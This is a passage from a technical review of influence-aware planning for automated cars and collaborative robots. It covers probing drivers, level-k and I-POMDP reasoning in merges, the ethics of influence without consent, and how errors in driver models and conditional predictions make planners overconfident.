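The team then tested eight people aged 21 to 26 in the simulator. Each drove with the active car and with the passive one, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Averaged across both versions, the car's estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing made the estimate significantly more accurate whether the driver was attentive or distracted. The test statistics are very large for a study of eight people (F = 1444.8 for the main comparison), probably because each drive supplied many readings, so they are weak evidence that the result would hold for other drivers.

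The active car also changed its behaviour as it learned. When the driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply, or backed away from the crossing. Even so, Sadigh reports that the car's basic objective wasn't enough to keep it safe, and that the car sometimes came dangerously close to the human's vehicle or collided with it.

The method assumes that the driver's type stays fixed during the encounter, but probing may change it. Sadigh and her co-workers give the example of a defensive driver who becomes more aggressive when a car nudges towards them. They also acknowledge that they didn't test whether people accept being probed.

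Some probes help the person. In one simulation, the car had to work out whether a driver alongside wanted to merge into its lane, so it slowed down and shifted away to make room. A driver who wanted to merge then started moving over, which revealed their intention, and completed the merge sooner than with a passive car. The car made room because that was the most informative action, and its objective contained no reward for helping.

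### Influence learned from recordings

These driving planners assume that people respond almost optimally according to their own cost functions. In many shared tasks, people make mistakes or lack information, and a good partner might steer them towards better choices. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) studied this using a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together.

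Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings to learn which actions lead to high scores, without experimenting on people. It can also combine pieces of different recordings. For example, one recording might show a player putting a plate on a counter by mistake, and another might show a player noticing a nearby plate, picking it up and serving the soup. Serving earns points, so the algorithm assigns a high value to situations where a plate is near the partner. It then assigns a high value to putting one there, even if no recorded player did so to influence a partner.

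The recordings for this experiment were 25 games between people, each 1,200 time steps long. Twenty followed the normal rules, and in the other five, one player was also secretly assigned to move ingredients to counters. The team then changed the scoring, for example by doubling the points when the human delivered the soup, and tested the agent with ten people. It scored higher than agents that imitated the recorded players and higher than one that had trained with simulated partners. In one game, the agent put a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion and served the soup. No player in the recordings passed a plate this way.

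In a second experiment, soups containing only tomatoes were worth double, and the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from their recent moves. The agent stood in the partner's way when they headed for the onions and went back to its own work when they turned to the tomatoes.

To check that the higher scores came from changes in people's behaviour, Hong and colleagues paired each agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the agents then scored about the same, so the best one wasn't simply better at cooking. The team also points out that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because players warm up and the first soup takes time to cook.

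### Steering people towards revealing choices

The driving planner favored actions likely to reduce its uncertainty the most. That can mislead a robot in a long task, where many goals begin with the same steps. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) instead look for critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next.

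For each goal a person might have, the robot has a set of plausible ways the person could pursue it, which it uses to assign a probability to each next action. The robot compares these probabilities for every pair of goals and adds up the differences. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the situation is a critical decision point. Suppose a person may be making a salad or a stew, and the ingredients for both are on the counter. The person's next action will show which one they are making, because the kale goes in the bowl for a salad and in the pan for a stew.

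The robot searches a tree of possible moves by both sides and scores each branch on task progress and on how revealing the resulting situation is. It makes the first move of the best branch, then plans again. In the kitchen, the robot tends to do jobs that suit many recipes, such as fetching water or a spoon. This helps whatever the person is cooking, and it leaves the person with jobs specific to their recipe.

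The team simulated 30 recipes, with the person and the robot taking turns. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. They also ran two recipes on a real robot arm, with one of the researchers as the human cook. The table gives the number of extra steps.

| Method | Simulation, average | Real robot, smoothie | Real robot, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
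| Maximum information gain, adapted from the driving work | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Helping with the likeliest goal (Bayesian Delegation) | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

In the simulation, the best method usually stopped making wrong guesses about halfway through the meal. The information-gain method did worse because it took specific actions too early, such as fetching an onion when the person was making a smoothie.

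The rules of the task probably make these differences larger. The robot can't wait or ask a question, so it has to act even when it is unsure, and every wrong guess wastes a step. The simulated cook also never makes a mistake or changes the recipe.

Ghose and colleagues used the same approach for a game of hide-and-seek between two wheeled robots. The hider has a secret route, but whenever it sees the seeker, it makes an evasive move that hides its plan. The seeker therefore shows itself to drive the hider towards a place where the possible routes separate, then moves out of sight and watches which route the hider takes.

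In the real-world trials, a researcher steered the hider along six set routes, with five trials for each. The seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. A seeker that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that simply closed in on the hider whenever it was visible took 24 steps longer. The method worked both when the robot was helping the person and when it was trying to defeat them. Neither set of real-world trials included people from outside the research team.

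### Influence without consent

One argument for influence-aware planning is that predict-then-plan can leave robots stalled and cars waiting. Sadigh and colleagues call conventional driving plans defensive and opaque, and argue that a car affects other drivers whether or not its planner accounts for this. When a car hesitates at a crossing, other people can't tell what it plans to do, but they can if it backs up. In a later overview, Sadigh calls the resulting behaviour more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. Human drivers also nudge towards a lane to see whether someone will let them in.

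Sun and colleagues object to what happens when such a planner has a selfish objective, such as cars cutting people off or inching forward at crossings. Inching forward is also one of the probes that Sadigh's team presents as useful coordination. The two groups agree about what the car does but disagree about whether it may do this to someone for its own benefit, and better predictions of the driver's reaction can't resolve that disagreement.

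*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on social robots, describes manipulation as influence exerted regardless of people's interests or even against them. It calls manipulation intentional when designers build aims such as compliance into the system's objective, but says it can also arise unintentionally during interaction. By this standard, backing up to let a driver go first is acceptable if the driver gains by it. Cutting in is harder to defend, because the planner uses the driver's interests only to predict when the driver will give way.

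Consent is a separate problem, because people may object to being tested even if no harm results. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which applies informed consent to social robots, points out that people can't consent to an interaction if the robot conceals its dangers. Someone cooking with a robot can learn beforehand how it behaves, and the robot could ask which meal they are making. A driver on a motorway hasn't agreed to be tested and has no practical way to refuse.

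It also matters whether an action would still work if the person knew its purpose. Backing up at a crossing would, because it is meant to tell the driver something true. A nudge that tests whether a driver is paying attention might not, because attentive drivers who know that the car will retreat if they hold speed have a reason to do so, and then they look the same as distracted drivers.

These objections don't apply to the mathematics, which works for any objective. In the one-number example, the selfish car moved in by 0.8. If the planner uses the same derivative to account for the driver's reaction but adds the driver's cost to the car's with equal weight, the car moves in by 0.5, and the driver's cost falls from 0.48 to 0.19.

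A planner's objective can also cover a whole road. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) uses automated cars' influence on human drivers to increase the number of vehicles a road can carry. Other methods, such as having automated cars travel close together in a line, are limited by what the human drivers around them do.

Sadigh also describes simulations in which some users of automated cars accept longer routes to relieve congestion. Average travel time was four times as long in the worst outcome with selfish cars as in the best with altruistic ones. These are the extremes, so the usual gain would be smaller. Here the burden falls on passengers, who can agree to it in return for a lower fare, rather than on a stranger who has to brake.

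A shared goal doesn't remove the risk, because the designers may choose the wrong goal. Hong and colleagues write that an agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach, but one that misunderstands what people value will steer them towards the wrong thing. Their example is recommender systems, which have led people to waste time on social media.

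## Nested models: what the machine thinks the person thinks

The driver in Sadigh's model reacts to the car but never tries to influence it, though real drivers may. Someone who expects automated cars to back off has a reason to hold speed. A planner that allowed for this would have a reason to make the car wait, which would confirm the driver's expectation. The car's best action depends on its prediction of what the driver will do, which depends on what the driver expects the car to do, and so on without end.

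A planner that follows this chain needs a nested model, which is a model of the person that contains the person's model of the machine. It also needs a rule for where the nesting stops, and different rules lead to different actions in the same merge.

### Level-k reasoning in the merge

The simplest rule is to stop at a fixed depth. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 party doesn't reason about the other party. A level-1 party best-responds to a level-0 party, a level-2 party best-responds to a level-1 party, and so on. This takes little computation, because each level adds one ordinary planning problem in which the other party's behaviour is already known.

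Suppose that at level 0 both parties in the merge carry on, so the machine cuts in and the driver holds speed. The table of costs then determines what each does at the higher levels.

| Level | Machine's action | Driver's action | Total cost if both are at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts in | Holds speed | 200 |
| 1 | Waits (5 instead of 100) | Brakes (6 instead of 100) | 9 |
| 2 | Cuts in (1 instead of 6) | Holds speed (0 instead of 3) | 200 |
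| 3 | Waits (5 instead of 100) | Brakes (6 instead of 100) | 9 |

A level-1 party expects the other to carry on, so it gives way. A level-2 party expects the other to give way, so it carries on. Higher levels continue to alternate between the two. Two level-1 parties both hesitate and two level-2 parties collide, although each has reasoned correctly from its assumption about the other.

The merge works only if one party's level is odd and the other's is even. A level-2 machine that meets a level-1 driver cuts in, for a total cost of 7, while a level-1 machine that meets a level-2 driver waits, for a total cost of 5. Reasoning at a higher level does not by itself make the parties safe or cooperative, because every party above level 0 still minimises its own cost.

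The choice of level 0 also matters. If level 0 is cautious, so that the machine waits and the driver brakes, then two level-1 parties each expect the other to yield, and both carry on and collide. The label "level-2 driver" therefore means little unless the designers also state what level 0 does.

The machine and the driver also collide if each thinks it is the leader. The machine cuts in and the driver holds speed, but each choice is right only if the other party follows. Since neither follows, each incurs a penalty of 100.

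### Other ways to end the regress

A cognitive hierarchy model gives a probability to each lower level that the other party could be at. In the merge, the machine cuts in only if it is more than 95% sure that the driver is at a level that brakes. The driver brakes unless they are about 97% sure that the machine will wait. When neither is that sure, the machine waits and the driver brakes, at a total cost of 9.

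The most general approach is the interactive POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model of planning for a machine that can't see everything that matters. The machine keeps a probability for each possible state of the world and updates it with each observation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended the model to several parties in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011). A car using the interactive version would also keep probabilities for what another driver wants, can see and believes, including that driver's beliefs about the car. With no one else on the road, the model reduces to an ordinary POMDP.

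This generality means that it takes a great deal of computation. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (Hoang and Low, 2013) explains that a probability distribution over another party's probability distributions can have infinitely many dimensions. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the number of steps planned. With only two possible observations at each step, a ten-step plan has to cover 1,024 sequences of observations. Nesting makes both problems worse. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the first problem by representing the beliefs at each level with a limited number of samples, but acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the number of plans. According to Hoang and Low, such methods have worked only on small, simple problems.

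Hoang and Low's cheaper version starts by assuming that both parties can see everything. Their level-0 party already plans, but against an opponent who acts at random. A level-k party responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, with equal weights unless the designers know better. The computing time is proportional to

k × h × |S|²

where k is the depth of reasoning, h is the number of steps and |S| is the number of possible states. Doubling the depth only doubles the work.

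Under this scheme, both parties in the merge hang back at level 0, because carrying on against a random opponent loses about 50 on average. At level 1, both carry on and collide. From level 2 onwards, at any depth a planner is likely to use, the mixture leaves each party unsure enough of the other that both hang back again.

The full method, I-POMDP Lite, puts these predictions into a planner that accounts for uncertainty about the state of the world, and it runs in polynomial time. It assumes that the other party sees everything and believes the machine does too. Hoang and Low prove that this assumption introduces little error at level 0 when both sides' sensors and controls are accurate, and they conjecture that the same is true at higher levels. A driver looking at a phone would break the assumption that the other party sees everything.

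A Nash equilibrium ends the regress differently. Each party's action is already a best response to the other's, so another round of reasoning changes nothing. Level-k reasoning reaches an equilibrium if it settles, but in the merge it never settles. Computing an equilibrium means solving for all parties together, and Fisac and colleagues note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Hoang and Low add that an equilibrium doesn't specify what to do once someone departs from it. It also assumes that people won't agree to depart from it together, although they often do.

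*Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) argues that all these methods need the two sides to agree on how they are reasoning. A level-2 planner needs a level-1 driver, for example, and a leader needs a follower. Its planner instead keeps every model of the driver that fits the driver's behaviour so far, then chooses the action with the best worst case across those models. In the merge, the worst-case loss is 100 for cutting in and 6 for waiting, so the machine waits until it can rule out a driver who would hold speed. In simulations of three common crash scenarios, this planner succeeded more often on average than planners that assumed an equilibrium.

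### Inferring a driver's level

A planner can also try to work out the driver's level during the encounter. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) do this in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*. They assume that drivers are at level 1 or level 2 and start with a probability of 50% for each. Their level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary obstacles, which makes level 1 cautious and level 2 aggressive, as in the merge.

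Every second, the planner compares the driver's movement with what a driver at each of the two levels would probably have done, and updates the probability of each level by Bayes' rule. It then plans three seconds ahead. Its objective includes only its own car's progress, but the plan must have at least a 99% chance of keeping a set distance from the other car.

Suppose that in the merge a level-1 driver has an 80% chance of easing off each second, and a level-2 driver has a 20% chance. If the driver eases off every second, the probability of level 1 rises from 50% to 80% after one second, 94% after two and 98% after three. Cutting in then has the lower expected cost, because the probability is above 95%. If a safety requirement raised the threshold to 99%, the machine would have to wait a fourth second, and the slip road might end first.

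Li and colleagues simulated an intersection, an overtaking manoeuvre and a forced merge. At the intersection and in the merge, the car went ahead of a level-1 driver but let a level-2 driver go first. When overtaking, it returned to its lane sooner if the other driver was at level 1 than if they were at level 2.

These are single examples without success rates, and the simulated drivers followed the same two models the planner was choosing between, while a real driver might fit neither. The planner also treats the driver's level as fixed throughout the encounter, and unlike Sadigh's probing car, it has no term in its objective for learning about the driver.

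### Training against successive levels

Another approach exposes the machine to many levels before it reaches the road. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) trained a car by trial and error in a simulated traffic jam. A broken-down car blocked its lane, and the gaps in the next lane were often only about two metres.

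The level-0 drivers followed hand-written rules, and some were more willing to yield than others. The team trained a level-1 car to merge among them, then a level-2 car to stay in its lane while level-0 and level-1 cars tried to merge. The level-3 car learned to merge among all the earlier types, and the pattern continued up to level 5. Training each level took about an hour on one processor.

The team then tested each car in traffic with different mixtures of levels, running 500 simulations for each combination. The merging cars at levels 1, 3 and 5 all succeeded more than 90% of the time. Levels 3 and 5 did better than level 1 in high-level traffic, including types they hadn't been trained on. Going from level 3 to level 5 made little difference.

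None of the trained cars was safe, since each collided in more than 2% of runs. Part of the reason may be the reward, which was +1 for getting past the blockage and −1 for a collision. If we ignore the reward's smaller terms, a merge with a 49% chance of a crash has a higher expected reward than staying put. Bouton and colleagues suggest changing the reward and adding an emergency brake. They didn't require a minimum gap for changing lanes, because large gaps were so rare that the car would have failed to merge.

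In *CHARMS*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a newer level-2 model by trial and error, then adjusted it to match recordings of real motorway drivers. Its car collided in 0.4% of 20-second simulated runs, compared with 2.3% for an earlier level-k model without that adjustment. The improvement probably comes more from the recordings than from depth of reasoning. The new car also drove more slowly, at 29 metres per second instead of 32.

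### How deeply people reason

Economists have estimated people's depth of reasoning from laboratory games. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

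Researchers on automated driving summarise these experiments slightly differently. Li and colleagues say that people are most often at level 1 or 2, while Bouton and colleagues say that a depth of 2 or 3 describes behaviour better than a Nash equilibrium does. Wang and colleagues cite an average of about 1.5 steps. Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, cite a maximum of level 3 in some experiments but warn that this may depend on the game.

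These estimates support using shallow models, but they aren't enough for a merging car to decide what to do. In the merge, level-1 drivers brake and level-2 drivers hold speed, so the average of 1.5 lies halfway between levels that act in opposite ways. One standard version of the theory assumes that drivers' levels follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of 1.5, and with each level behaving as in the table above, about 48% of drivers would brake, but the machine would need to be 95% sure that a driver will brake.

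There is also little reason to expect drivers to reason to the same depth as players in a guessing game. Drivers have less time, but they have traffic rules, habits and a view of the other car. Albaba and Yildiz, as well as Sarkar and colleagues, have compared such models with recorded traffic, which gives more direct evidence than laboratory games do.

Some level-k planners use almost no nesting. Lei and Zhu (2022), in *Cognitive Level-k Meta-Learning for Safe and Pedestrian-Aware Autonomous Driving*, apply the idea to cars and jaywalkers and stop at a level-2 car because, they argue, people rarely think further. In their main experiment, a level-1 car faced level-0 pedestrians, who ignored the car and either walked at a set speed or moved randomly. A level-1 machine facing a level-0 person is doing predict-then-plan. The car had fewer collisions than one with ordinary training, but Lei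 and Zhu told it which type of pedestrian it was facing.

### A long game above a short plan

Level-k models limit how many times each side reasons about the other, while the hierarchical planner of Fisac and colleagues limits how far ahead the two sides look. Its coarse five-second game has ten steps, and both the car and the driver can revise their plans at every step. The car still leads within each step, since the driver responds to its current action, but the driver no longer has to treat the car's whole future path as fixed.

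The computer solves the game backwards from the last step. At that step, neither side has later steps to consider, so the driver's probable response to each action of the car depends only on the driver's immediate reward. The computer uses these responses to find the car's best last action. Once it knows the value of every situation at the last step, it can solve the step before, and so on back to the present. The model treats the driver as more likely, but not certain, to choose better actions, so the driver needn't be perfectly rational.

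An extra step can reverse the outcome of the merge. Suppose the machine first edges over, the driver then brakes or speeds up, and the machine completes the merge or drops back. The driver's penalty for speeding up is 1, while the machine's penalty for dropping back is 6, slightly more than for waiting from the start.

If the driver has sped up, the machine drops back, because completing the merge would carry a penalty of 100. The driver can foresee this and speeds up, for a penalty of 1, instead of braking, for a penalty of 6. Edging over would therefore give the machine a penalty of 6, so it waits, for a penalty of 5. In the one-step version, the machine cut in because the driver had no chance to contest the gap.

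This method is limited by the number of situations it has to evaluate. Describing the positions and movements of two cars takes eight numbers, and a grid with 20 values for each would have 25.6 billion cells. A grid for four numbers would have only 160,000. The long game therefore uses simpler physics. Fisac and colleagues solve this game in advance and store the results in a table that the half-second planner uses.

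They demonstrate this with a simulated car that catches up with a slower driver in the left lane of a two-lane motorway. The driver prefers the left lane, and the car's objective rewards both being in that lane and being ahead. As the car approaches, the long game gives a high value to the space directly behind the driver, because pressure from there may persuade them to move over. If the driver stays in the lane, the right lane becomes more valuable, and the car changes lanes and overtakes. Neither manoeuvre brings a benefit within half a second, so the short planner on its own would be unlikely to start one.

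The longer horizon makes the car more flexible, but the car's objective still rewards getting ahead and doesn't count the driver's discomfort, so the car closes up behind the driver.

### Leader and follower as changeable roles

The double-leader collision happens because each party keeps the role it started with. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) assumes instead that a driver may switch roles after watching the car.

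Their follower is cautious and chooses the action with the best worst case. In the merge, the machine waits if it is a follower, because waiting limits its worst result to 6 instead of 100. A driver who is a follower brakes for the same reason. A leader assumes the other party is a follower and keeps going. Two followers therefore both hesitate, as two level-1 parties do, and two leaders collide, as two level-2 parties do.

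In this model, the driver estimates the car's role from its movements and tends to take the opposite one. The car's planner uses this tendency to predict the driver's movements over five seconds. It first predicts a short period for each role the driver might currently have. It then estimates which role the driver will have adopted after seeing the car's behaviour, and predicts the remaining time. The car picks the best of eleven speed profiles, provided that it has at least a 98% chance of staying 7.5 metres from the other vehicle.

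The team simulated an intersection where whoever reaches the line first has priority. Each row of the table comes from 1,000 runs that varied the driver's starting speed and position slightly. The chance of switching is the probability that the driver changes role when the car's behaviour suggests it.

| Car's planner | Driver starts as | Driver's chance of switching | Chance assumed by the car | Car arrives first |
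|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leader-follower | Leader | 100% | – | 0% |
| Ordinary leader-follower | Follower | 100% | – | 97.9% |
| Persuasive | Leader | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Persuasive | Follower | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Persuasive | Leader | 30% | 100% | 78.1% |
| Persuasive | Leader | 100% | 98% | 78.9% |
| Persuasive | Leader | 100% | 95% | 0% |

Drivers who had intended to go first usually gave way to the persuasive car. There were no collisions, even when the driver was much less willing to switch than the car assumed. But when the car assumed a 95% chance of switching, it never went ahead of a driver who started as leader. He and colleagues link this sudden change to the safety requirement. The 5% risk that the driver won't give way exceeds the 2% the planner allows. An overconfident model leaves out that risk, so the requirement restrains the car only if its model allows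 for being wrong.

No people took part in the tests, and He and colleagues leave trials with human drivers to future work. The simulated driver used the same role-switching model that the planner contained. They present persuasion as a way to promote cooperation, but the car's reward covers only its own progress, effort and collisions.

### Longer planning and cooperation

Looking further ahead can make a machine more cooperative if the other party will cooperate in return. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues tested this in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), using simulated agents that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, each player cooperates or defects. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

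Each agent maximised (1 − λ) times its own points plus λ times its partner's, where λ is its concern for the partner. With λ at 0.3, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation rate from 0.470 to 0.947 against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move. There was no large change in that rate against any other fixed strategy tested.

An agent that looks one round ahead defects when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, because defecting is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to the agent and cooperating is worth 3. It cooperates when tit-for-tat is about to defect, because cooperating is then worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and defecting is worth 1. It would therefore alternate, which roughly matches the rate of 0.470. An agent that looks two rounds ahead cooperates, because cooperating first is worth up to 3 + 3.5 = 6.5, while defecting first is worth at most 3.5 +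 1.5 = 5. It plans again in the next round and cooperates again for the same reason.

When the partner was a one-round planner with the same λ, having the agent look further ahead slightly reduced cooperation. With λ at 0.3 and a three-round horizon, the share of rounds in which both cooperated fell from 0.195 to 0.141. These partners barely responded to the agent's previous move, so cooperating in one round gained the agent little in later rounds.

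Albarracin and colleagues also found that predicting the partner wasn't enough to produce cooperation. Agents with no concern for each other never both cooperated, whether or not they learned to model their partners. When their concern for each other (λ) was 0.6 and they had the same ability to model partners, both cooperated in 95% of rounds. But all these agents looked only one round ahead. A completely selfish agent that planned two rounds against tit-for-tat would start by cooperating, because cooperating first is worth up to 3 + 5 = 8 and defecting first is worth at most 6.

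Two drivers merging on a motorway have little chance of this kind of return, since they will probably never meet again. A hospital robot that passes the same nurses every day is closer to the repeated game, if the nurses respond to how it treated them last time.

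## When the model of the person is wrong

In the merge, a machine that acts as leader expects cutting in to cost 1, because its model predicts that the driver will brake. Suppose that the driver instead fails to react with probability p, perhaps because they are looking at a phone. Cutting in then costs 1 with probability 1 − p and 100 with probability p, so its average cost is

1 + 99p

Waiting costs 5, so a self-interested machine cuts in whenever p is below 4/99, or about 4%. (The earlier threshold was 5% because a fixed forecast makes the driver just as likely to brake when the machine waits, and that makes waiting slightly more expensive.)

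A small error in p can make cutting in much more dangerous than the machine calculates. If the model puts p at 2% and the true figure is 8%, the machine calculates an average cost of 2.98, but the actual average is 8.92. About one cut-in in twelve ends in a collision, even though the model is right about 92% of drivers. The opposite error is much less serious, because waiting for a driver who would have braked adds only 4 to the cost, while cutting in on one who doesn't react adds 95.

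Raising the penalty for a collision makes the machine more careful, but it also makes the model harder to check. If the penalty is 10,000 instead of 100, the machine cuts in only if p, the chance that the driver won't brake, is below 0.04% instead of 4%. To be 95% confident that p is below 4%, a tester would have to see about 75 drivers in a row brake. For 0.04%, the tester would have to see about 7,500, all in situations like the one the machine will face.

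### Driver models and real drivers

Most influence-aware planners have been tested only with simplified drivers, either simulated ones or volunteers steering a car on a screen. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, argue that designers should first test the driver model on its own, against recordings of real traffic. They rebuilt the inverse-reinforcement-learning model from Sadigh's planner, with weights for speed, lane position, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. They then compared the model with drone recordings of German motorways.

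The recordings contained 5,581 suitable lane changes to the left. The team fitted the model separately to each one, then had it drive from the same starting position. This should have been easy, because the model was repeating the lane change it had been fitted to and was given the exact paths the neighbouring cars would take.

The fitting procedure failed for 2,302 of the lane changes. For the other 3,279, the model behaved as follows.

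| What the model did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the human driver had | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in its lane | 18.1% |
| Drove off the road | 15.0% |

Many of the collisions came from the way the model represents danger. Its penalty for being near another car has a fixed shape, and the fitting procedure can change only the weight. When a person makes an ordinary, safe lane change with another car nearby, the procedure can fit this only by lowering the weight, as if the person cared little about collisions. The modelled driver still has no reason to enter the penalised area, so it stays in its lane and runs into the vehicle ahead.

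The model also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, too short to capture the benefit of overtaking a truck. A longer horizon might have improved the results, but Siebinga and colleagues didn't test one. They expect more data to help only slightly, because the fault is in the features rather than the weights.

These figures don't provide a value of p for the merge, because the recorded drivers were changing lanes, not responding to a merging car. The team also didn't connect the model to a planner, so they can't tell which errors would cause problems. Some would make a car too cautious, because the model predicts that other drivers will close gaps faster than they do, which makes them look aggressive. Others would be dangerous. If the model wrongly predicts that a neighbour will stay in their lane, the car may accelerate into a space that the neighbour is about to take.

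Drivers also differ from place to place. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues, December 2025) reports a virtual-reality study of 85 pairs of drivers, 42 in Israel and 43 in New York. Each driver wore a headset and used a steering wheel and pedals. The two drivers approached an unsigned crossing from opposite directions, both with instructions to turn left. Timed traffic lights earlier on the route made them likely to meet.

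Whoever arrived first nearly always went first. DiPirro and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a driver's acceleration and steering from how far apart the cars are and how far the driver has strayed from a standard path. When the cars were farther apart, drivers approaching the crossing tended to speed up in New York and slow down in Israel. Chance alone would produce such a difference about 2% of the time. They think the New York drivers were taking advantage of the empty space, while the Israeli drivers may have been hesitating.

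The study included no automated car and tested the team's own formula rather than a planner's predictions. The sample was also small, and the paper reports its size inconsistently, giving 42 usable encounters in one place and a breakdown that adds up to 52 in another. Even so, the results are a reason against using one set of weights for every driver, as Sadigh's basic planner does. A model fitted in one city could put p above 4% in another city where it is actually below, or the reverse.

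### Why recorded merges mislead

Engineers train many predictors on recordings of ordinary traffic. Suppose half of all drivers make room for merging cars, and human drivers merge only in front of those. The other driver then brakes in every recorded merge, so a predictor trained on the recordings estimates p as 0. If the machine merges in front of everyone, and one in five of the unwilling drivers fails to react, p is actually 10%. The average cost of cutting in is then 10.9 instead of the predicted 1.

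The recordings accurately show what drivers did when the other car did u, which gives a conditional prediction, P(v | x, u). The machine needs an interventional prediction, P(v | x, do(u)), of what drivers would do if the machine did u regardless of what the drivers were doing. The two predictions differ here because the merging drivers chose when to merge by watching the other driver.

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a planner that uses conditional predictions to answer the question, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue that these predictions make the planner overconfident, even if the predictor has the exact position and speed of every car.

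In their example, a human driver and a robot car are heading for the same point, each 15 metres away. The human is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the human would normally go first. The robot considers accelerating hard to go first instead. If both drivers were human, the slower one would rarely do this unless the faster one had already slowed down. A conditional predictor that receives the robot's whole plan therefore infers that the human must be slowing down.

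In 10,000 simulated trials, the conditional prediction was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the robot carried out the plan regardless, the human sometimes didn't yield, and when they did, they started slowing much later than predicted. The predictor had in effect assumed that the human knew the robot's plan in advance.

Tang and colleagues then used nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, to look for the same error in Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts the movements of road users. They divided the recording car's next six seconds of movement into three parts and measured how much each part improved the network's predictions of other people's movements in the first two seconds. The second and third parts shouldn't help, because nobody can react to a movement that hasn't happened yet. The team also tested the network after blocking the connection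 that let later movements affect earlier predictions.

| Part of the car's future path | Reduction in error, original network | Reduction in error, connection blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 3.3 cm | 1.6 cm |
| 2–4 seconds | 1.2 cm | 0.0 cm |
| 4–6 seconds | 1.1 cm | 0.0 cm |

About 40% of the original network's improvement came from information that no driver could have had. The amounts are small because they average over a lot of traffic where people barely affect one another. Tang and colleagues couldn't measure how many collisions the error would cause, since that would require a planner that acts on the predictions.

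Ordinary benchmarks can't detect this error because they compare predictions with recordings that contain the same pattern. On one measure, based on the probability assigned to what people actually did, the original network scored 13.4% better than a version without the car's future path. With the connection blocked, it scored only 4.8% better. A team that chose its predictor by this measure would therefore choose the overconfident one.

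Blocking the connection doesn't solve the problem in the first example, where the merging drivers saw who was willing to make room. If they relied on a wave or a glance that the recording lacks, the predictor will still wrongly attribute the other drivers' reaction to the merge. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a model can take the machine's action as an input and still not show how people would respond to an action the machine didn't choose.

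In some planners, the error is an accepted approximation. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) predicts what a driver would do if the automated car weren't there and attributes any difference from that prediction to the car. The paper acknowledges that the driver may instead be braking for someone three cars ahead.

The most direct solution would be an experiment in which the car merges at random moments and records what happens. Howard (2023), in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, rules this out on public roads and instead simulates how a scene would have developed if a driver had decided differently. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) also uses simulation, with a learned model of driver behaviour controlling every vehicle. If each simulated driver reacts only to what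 has already happened, the prediction can't use information from the future. But the prediction is only as good as the driver model, and Siebinga and colleagues showed that such models can be very poor.

Sadigh's nudges come closer to an experiment, because the car decides when to nudge. But if the car nudges mainly when a driver already looks willing, its records will have the same bias as recordings of human drivers. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) discusses this problem for cars that send prompts to the person at the wheel. The prompts may seem to work because the system sends them in easier situations. The paper recommends recording the rule that selected each action, including the decision to do nothing.

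### Lowering confidence after a surprise

A planner can also keep an imperfect model and watch for signs that it is failing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this with one extra number, β, in the formula that makes low-cost actions more probable. Written with costs, the formula is

P(v | x) ∝ exp(−β × cost of v)

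If β is 0, the person is equally likely to do anything, and if β is large, the person almost always does what is best under the model. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule whenever the person moves. When the person departs from the model, the low values become more probable, so the forecast spreads out and the robot keeps further away.

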